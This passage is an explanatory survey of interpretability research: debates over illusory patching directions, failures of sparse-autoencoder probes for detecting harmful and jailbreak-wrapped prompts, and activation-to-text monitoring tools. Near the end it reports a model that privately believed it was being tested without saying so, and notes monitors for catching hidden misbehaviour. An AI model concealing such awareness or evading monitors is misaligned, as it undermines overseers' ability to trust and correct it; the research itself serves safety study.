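ROME edits a fact by changing one MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, which has an effect similar to subspace patching. On a hidden activation $x$, the edit adds $(b \cdot x)\,a$ to the layer's output, while patching along $v$ with a value from $x'$ adds $(v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\,Wv$. Both add a fixed vector scaled by a number that depends on the activation. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with a one-dimensional intervention similar to patching. The imitation had practically no effect without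 its null-space part.

An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain an earlier finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that ROME also works in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit is fine if the aim is to change the model's answer, but its success does not show that the layer stored the fact.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the usual size. They learned a direction in its hidden activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This removed even more of the logit difference than patching along the direction in the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, but it passes on information from its input, and its output matrix can still write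 to the directions that later heads read. The existence of an illusory direction therefore depends more on where the layer is than on what it has learned.

### The reply

In January 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues, including developers of DAS, responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which rejects the word "illusion". They agree that such directions will be common in MLPs, but regard them as a property of distributed representations, which spread information over many neurons. A network's inputs make its activations vary in certain directions, and these need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. A good representation may well lie partly in that null space, so if removing that part loses the effect, this does not show that the representation is spurious.

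They also dispute that DAS found anything in the MLP. GPT-2 does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and in earlier work on another model they reached interchange accuracies of around 85%. They therefore read an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find relevant structure. They argue that the logit metric can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference without changing the model's behaviour.

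That example is a fair warning about the metric, but in this experiment removing 46.7% of the logit difference was a substantial change, lowering the odds from 33:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share the position signal, so one of them can matter without being able to reverse the answer alone. Results in the reply support this. When Wu and colleagues applied DAS to single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two that Wang's team had identified as carrying the signal. Low accuracy for one component is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing.

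The objection to the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the other prompt's answer, which is not an interesting algorithm, and that it would probably not work for other facts. This objection does not apply to the name experiment, which used new names and templates for testing.

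The two sides disagree more about terminology and metrics than about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, got nearly the same accuracies (70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP), and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They would see any confirmed case of a direction working through a dormant pathway as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

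### Does the null-space test reject good directions?

To support their main objection, Wu and colleagues apply the null-space test to the toy network's $h_3$, which everyone regards as the good direction. The output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ along it is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Putting this shorter vector in the patching formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The good direction loses 80% of its effect, so it counts as illusory under the test.

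The number is correct for that vector, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{5}$ along it, so the patch adds $(0, 1.6, 0.8)$, and the output is

$$1 + 2 \cdot 1.6 + 0.8 = 5$$

The good direction now keeps its whole effect, but so does the illusory direction. Its row-space part (what remains after removing the null-space part) also points along $(0, 2, 1)$, so it becomes the same vector after rescaling.

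| Direction | Output when patched | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$, good | 5 | 1.8 (20% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, illusory | 5 | 2.6 (40% of the effect) | 5 (100%) |

With or without rescaling, the test does not single out the illusory direction in the toy network. Without rescaling, it even favours the illusory direction over the good one. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot be a general definition of an illusion. They add in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, and that this makes the apparent illusion larger. The claim that it becomes larger looks wrong, since rescaling removes the apparent illusion in the toy network.

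The test is more informative in GPT-2 than in the toy network. The toy network has a single output, so its row space has one direction, and every row-space part becomes the same vector after rescaling. The row space of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, so a direction's row-space part can fail to carry the signal. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is therefore evidence. The whole-layer result of −8% supports the same conclusion without depending on this test.

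### How much of the effect belongs to the network?

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn the comparison with the whole layer into a general method. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. The MLP direction contributes 46.7% and the whole layer −8%, so by this rule the rest of the layer must contribute about −55%.

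DAS finds such parts because of its training objective. An objective that rewards larger effects selects directions whose effect is larger than that of the whole activation. In the toy network, the direction with the largest effect would raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, although the run that supplies the patch outputs only 5. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS with its usual objective had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at most places inside the networks they examined. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation. Even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful, has an effect 17 percentage points larger than that of patching the whole residual stream.

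The comparison shows how much of an effect the network itself produces at a given place. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not claim that this is enough to tell whether the excess is an illusion or latent structure. The comparison does not help in the toy network, because the good direction, the illusory direction and the whole hidden state all give 5.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out how often DAS uses pathways that a model does not. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. When a pathway involved unusual activity in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on a task about "he" and "she" depended mainly on that pathway. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on such activity.

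This low figure is only partly reassuring. The same check missed nearly all planted pathways in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend patching because they expect fewer illusions there, so the result provides little evidence about directions inside MLPs.

### What could justify a preferred basis?

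Makelov and colleagues admit that calling an explanation illusory presupposes a true one, and that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation. Their own toy network shows the difficulty. Instead of using $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ as axes, one can describe the same hidden state with three other perpendicular axes:

| New axis | Value on input $x$ | Weight to the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
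| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | $x/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | carries the input |
| $(-1, 1, -2)/\sqrt{6}$ | $-3x/\sqrt{6}$ | 0 | disconnected |
| $(-1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ | 0 | $\sqrt{3}$ | dormant |

The network computes exactly what it did before, but the illusory direction is now the carrier. The old carrier, $h_3$, has become a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, which is how Makelov and colleagues define an illusion. Wu and colleagues also describe the network as computing $x - x + x$, where two copies of the input cancel and one remains. They take this as a sign that several correct causal descriptions can fit one network.

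Makelov and colleagues reply that real models have distinct parts, and that the MLP direction in GPT-2 would look faithful only if the new axes mixed the MLP's activations with those in the residual stream. These parts seem to do different work, so explanations that mix them would be more complicated. Treating the direction as faithful would also mean believing that every MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it contains two strong signals that happen to cancel, even if the MLP's weights are random. These are good reasons to reject the MLP direction, but they depend on a judgement about which description is simpler and on the assumption that components are the right units.

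It also helps little with directions inside one component. In an MLP, the nonlinear function is some reason to treat neurons as the natural axes, but the residual stream has no such axes. Makelov and colleagues consider two directions in the residual stream faithful, one learned with DAS and one computed from what the name-copying heads respond to. The cosine similarity between these directions is about 0.78, so they are nearly 40 degrees apart.

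Another standard is to choose the direction along which real inputs vary the activations. In the toy network, this is $(1, 0, 1)$, whatever axes one uses to describe the activations. Patching along it turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(5, 0, 5)$, a state that a real input produces. Patching along any other direction either leaves the state unchanged or produces one that no real input does. This standard therefore selects neither $h_3$ nor the illusory direction. But the direction it selects includes the useless $h_1$, and in a larger network a different set of inputs could select a different direction.

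Causality researchers describe the general problem as one of identifiability. Evidence identifies an explanation if it rules out all the rivals, but often it leaves several that fit equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this to patching in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A successful patch shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component would serve as well. Similarly, adding a vector that makes a model refuse requests shows that the vector can control refusal, but not that the model has an internal variable for refusal.

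In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues propose using more varied evidence. For example, texts in which sentiment changes but topic does not may show which of the two a direction represents. One kind of sparse autoencoder is trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It has been proved to recover those concepts up to order and scale, provided the data vary enough. The proof rests on assumptions that researchers have to check for a real model. Joshi and colleagues also stress that identifiability concerns what the evidence can determine, not which entities exist.

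This suggests that a label should claim only what is true under every equally good description. In the toy network, "the hidden layer carries $x$" is true in every basis, while "$h_3$ carries $x$" depends on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, the evidence that the residual stream after layer 8 carries name position is strong and does not depend on a basis. A claim about one direction there needs further evidence, such as which heads write to it and which read from it.

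## Labels judged by usefulness: Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also test labels by checking whether they are useful in practice. If SAE latents capture the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks such as spotting dangerous requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that ordinary linear probes beat SAEs in such a test. The team set aside its basic research on SAEs for the time being. It is harder to say whether the result means that the latents are not the model's concepts.

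### Detecting harmful intent

The task was to tell from a prompt whether the user wanted something harmful. Smith and colleagues used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, where probes worked most reliably.

They wrapped some harmful requests in a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training, for instance by asking it to play a role. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocent, such as a count of the request's words. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

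The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 of the same kind. Another 3,850 examples were out of distribution because they came from different collections and used disguises that did not occur in training.

A dense linear probe gives a prompt the score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation and every entry can count. A $k$-sparse SAE probe uses only a set $S$ of $k$ latents:

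$$s_k(x) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x), \qquad |S| = k$$

The researchers usually took each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. They chose latents either by how much average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts or by using a regression that penalizes large weights. Both methods gave similar results.

Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to cope better than dense ones with harmful intent disguised in new ways. A probe can learn patterns that hold only in its training examples, but enough data fixes that. Spurious correlations are harder to eliminate because they hold throughout one collection of data but not elsewhere. The researchers assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each concept had its own latent or small group of latents. A probe limited to a few latents would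 then use the ones for those concepts and have little room for anything else, while a dense probe could also use many faint, incidental patterns.

### What the probes achieved

Instead, the dense probe did much better than single latents. Its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single latents could not fit even the training set.

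Sparse probes did better with more latents. They needed about 20 to fit the training set. With 5 or more, they came close to the dense probe but generally still did slightly worse. These sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones.

The SAEs' training data was one possible reason they did worse than the dense probe. Google DeepMind had trained the published SAEs on the chat model's activations, but on ordinary text instead of the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed only about half the gap, although the best single latent then came close to the probe in some cases. Training new SAEs on conversations from the start brought no clear further gain.

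Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$, so for any direction $u$

$$u \cdot x = u \cdot \hat{x} + u \cdot e$$

A probe on $\hat{x}$ can draw on every latent that fired, but it never sees $e$. This table gives the loss in performance compared with a probe on the original activations:

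| SAE | Training set | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is tiny on familiar prompts and many times larger on new ones, so the SAEs seem to discard information that matters mainly when the disguise changes. These probes had no limit on the number of latents, so choosing too few can't explain this part of the failure.

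### Why the sparse probes may have failed

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, which have very different implications for what the latents represent.

Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few of the model's concepts. Suppose the model has no general concept of harmful intent, only separate concepts for twenty kinds of harm, with perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_{20}$ of length 1. A probe can still learn the direction

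$$u = d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{20}$$

If a prompt adds $s\,d_j$ to the activation, then $u \cdot (s\,d_j) = s$, whichever kind of harm the prompt concerns, so the probe detects all twenty kinds with a single direction. A perfect SAE would have twenty accurate latents but none for "harmful intent", because that would be a category used by the researchers, not by the model.

If good SAEs cannot isolate a concept that people need, Smith and colleagues would still count that as a fundamental problem with SAEs. Alternatively, "harmful intent" may be too vague, depending heavily on the judgement of whoever labels the prompts, though it would then be surprising that linear probes generalize so well.

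Another possibility is that the model uses a few suitable concepts but the SAE fails to learn them cleanly, for example because of feature absorption. Of the explanations, this one counts most directly against the labels, because a latent called "violence" would not quite track the model's concept of violence.

Or the dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so the probe has to approximate them with the available latents. In that case, the existing labels could be correct even though the list is incomplete. The results on reconstructions fit this explanation well.

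Finally, the SAE may represent spurious patterns, such as the presence of a question mark, just as well as relevant ones. If all the harmless prompts in a training set are questions and none of the harmful ones are, a sparse probe can fit the data as well with a "question mark" latent as with a "violence" latent. This could happen even if the latents were accurate and the dictionary complete. The remedy would be to remove the misleading latents by hand. Smith and colleagues had in effect done much of this already by cleaning misleading patterns out of the data before the comparison.

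They suspect a mixture of these causes. The dense probe's success shows only that the activations carry information about harmful intent, which is not enough to tell the causes apart. The researchers did not alter the probe's direction to see whether the model uses it. A commenter on the post reported that directions from linear probes had classified text well in earlier experiments but did not work for steering a model.

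### A perfect dictionary might not have helped

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiment really tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Even if an SAE broke activations down completely into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its latents might generalize no better than a dense probe. Marks thought the arguments for expecting better generalization had been fairly weak from the start.

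Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use the labels. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues started with a classifier of short biographies that wrongly relied on gender, and removed the latents that seemed to concern gender. They needed no labelled examples that isolated gender from everything else. Unlike sparse probing, this test depends on the labels, because someone who trusts a wrong label removes the wrong latent. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

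Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, replied that the probing result was one of several reasons for the change of direction. Nanda would have accepted SAE probes that came close to linear probes. The large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Nanda argued that, for someone who justifies SAEs by their usefulness, failure on an important task counts against them in either case.

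Both can be right because they address different questions. Nanda's argument is a good reason to use a linear probe to detect harmful requests, but neither it nor the quoted remark shows whether the latents match the model's concepts.

A reader of the post illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the model has a concept of "schmarmful" intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A latent that captured schmarmful intent exactly would detect harmful requests slightly unreliably, yet it would be the right latent for understanding the model. The reader suggested using the probes to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The Google DeepMind study could not show whether the probes could do so, because it deliberately ignored refusals when labelling the prompts.

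### The wider evidence and the decision

Kantamneni, Engels and Rajamanoharan ran a similar comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), testing SAE probes against simpler methods on 113 datasets, under difficult conditions such as scarce data, wrong labels and shifts in the kind of text. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets. The researchers also ran an easier test, which required SAE probes only to add something to standard methods, not to beat them. Combining SAE probes with standard methods did not consistently outperform a combination of standard methods alone.

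The SAE probes did best on simple datasets with one highly relevant latent, and when many of the labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group called its results "substantially more negative" than earlier ones and warned that low reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. Rajamanoharan worked on this study and the Google DeepMind one, so they are not wholly independent.

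The evidence was mixed. Anthropic researchers found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting prompts about the misuse of biology when they used each latent's strongest activation across the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that attention probes, which can also gather information from many tokens, often removed this kind of advantage. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

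Smith and colleagues called their result disheartening but said it didn't justify a change of direction by itself. Their other reasons were disappointing attempts to use SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them, known flaws such as absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. Most of the clear improvements SAEs had shown over simpler methods were on narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognizing a particular kind of computer code.

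For these reasons they decided to "deprioritise" fundamental SAE research, at least for the short term. They kept SAEs as a tool and did not advise everyone else to abandon them. They said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws, and they welcomed Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that such progress was possible. But they thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

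The post also describes a weakness in how researchers grade labels. In the usual method, a language model reads a latent's label and predicts how strongly the latent will fire on various passages. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, and researchers average the scores over all latents. This average gives equal weight to a latent that fires on half of all tokens and one that almost never fires.

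Suppose 990 latents each score 0.9 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, while 10 latents each score 0.1 and fire on 50% of tokens. The simple average is about 0.89, which looks excellent. If $s_i$ is a latent's score and $p_i$ the share of tokens on which it fires, the average weighted by frequency is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.9 + 5 \times 0.1}{0.99 + 5} \approx 0.23$$

Nearly every latent has a good label, but most firings come from the few with poor labels. In the SAEs that Smith and colleagues examined, latents that fired more often tended to have lower scores. Someone reading the labels of the latents that fire on a given prompt would therefore see more poor labels than the average across latents suggests.

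None of these studies can compare an SAE's latents with the model's true concepts, because nobody has a list of those. In synthetic tests, researchers build artificial activations from features they chose, so they can check which ones an SAE recovers. In one such test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. This is more direct evidence than a failed probe that SAEs can miss features that are present. The result applies to real models only to the extent that their activations resemble the artificial ones, and Gemma 2's activations may not be built from a fixed list of features.

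### Labels that helped people understand the data

Smith and colleagues did find one good use for the latents, which was spotting flaws in the dataset. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. When the researchers looked at the data, they saw that some harmless prompts were questions but all the harmful ones were instructions. They also found other formatting differences between the two sets and removed them.

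Without this clean-up, the dense probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse on new prompts, so the final comparison understates what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, except by reading the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activate a linear probe.

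"Question mark" was a naive label, but it did no harm because the researchers used it as a hint about where to look and then checked the prompts themselves. It would have been just as useful if the latent had actually responded to polite requests for information. Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on one model can help clean data intended for another, since the aim is to learn about the data. Success at this task is therefore no evidence about the concepts of the model that will use the data.

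In the discussion that followed the post, another participant compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what to look for. The groups are often a helpful first guide, but they can have odd gaps or misplaced boundaries, and a supervised method usually works better once someone has a definite hypothesis. The participant therefore thought SAEs were unlikely to discover the "true representational directions" of a model. Marks largely agreed, having always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms, and added that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts should be more disappointed.

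### From dictionaries to descriptions

Work on SAEs continued more modestly. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models, in December 2025, the same month that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out the team's new approach. Anthropic was still studying features in 2026, and its *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 include work on predicting whether a feature will steer the model's behaviour from its connections to later parts of the model. Cammarata argues that researchers can skip the second network and study neurons directly.

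Anthropic has also developed tools that produce text instead of a list of latents. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation into a written description. The other, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

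$$x \;\longrightarrow\; V(x) = \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; R(V(x)) = \hat{x}$$

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. This method passes the activation through ordinary language, so nobody has to label latents afterwards. Kantamneni and Marks worked on it.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to investigate a model trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This matters because in an earlier exercise of this kind, a plain search through the training data had rivaled SAEs.

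Like feature labels, these descriptions may be wrong. The training rewards descriptions from which $R$ can rebuild the activation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret. A false statement could survive if it helped with reconstruction, for example because $V$ and $R$ had come to use a phrase in an unusual way. The descriptions did become more informative during training, but they need checking as much as two-word labels do.

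The Jacobian lens instead reads out concepts from a model's middle layers using Jacobians, matrices that record how much values in later layers change when values in earlier layers change slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each and gives little weight to clusters with poor readouts. This version was better at revealing intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, but it needs a filter to remove spurious words from the results.

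Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. For years it mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving easier. The need was also growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their output. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
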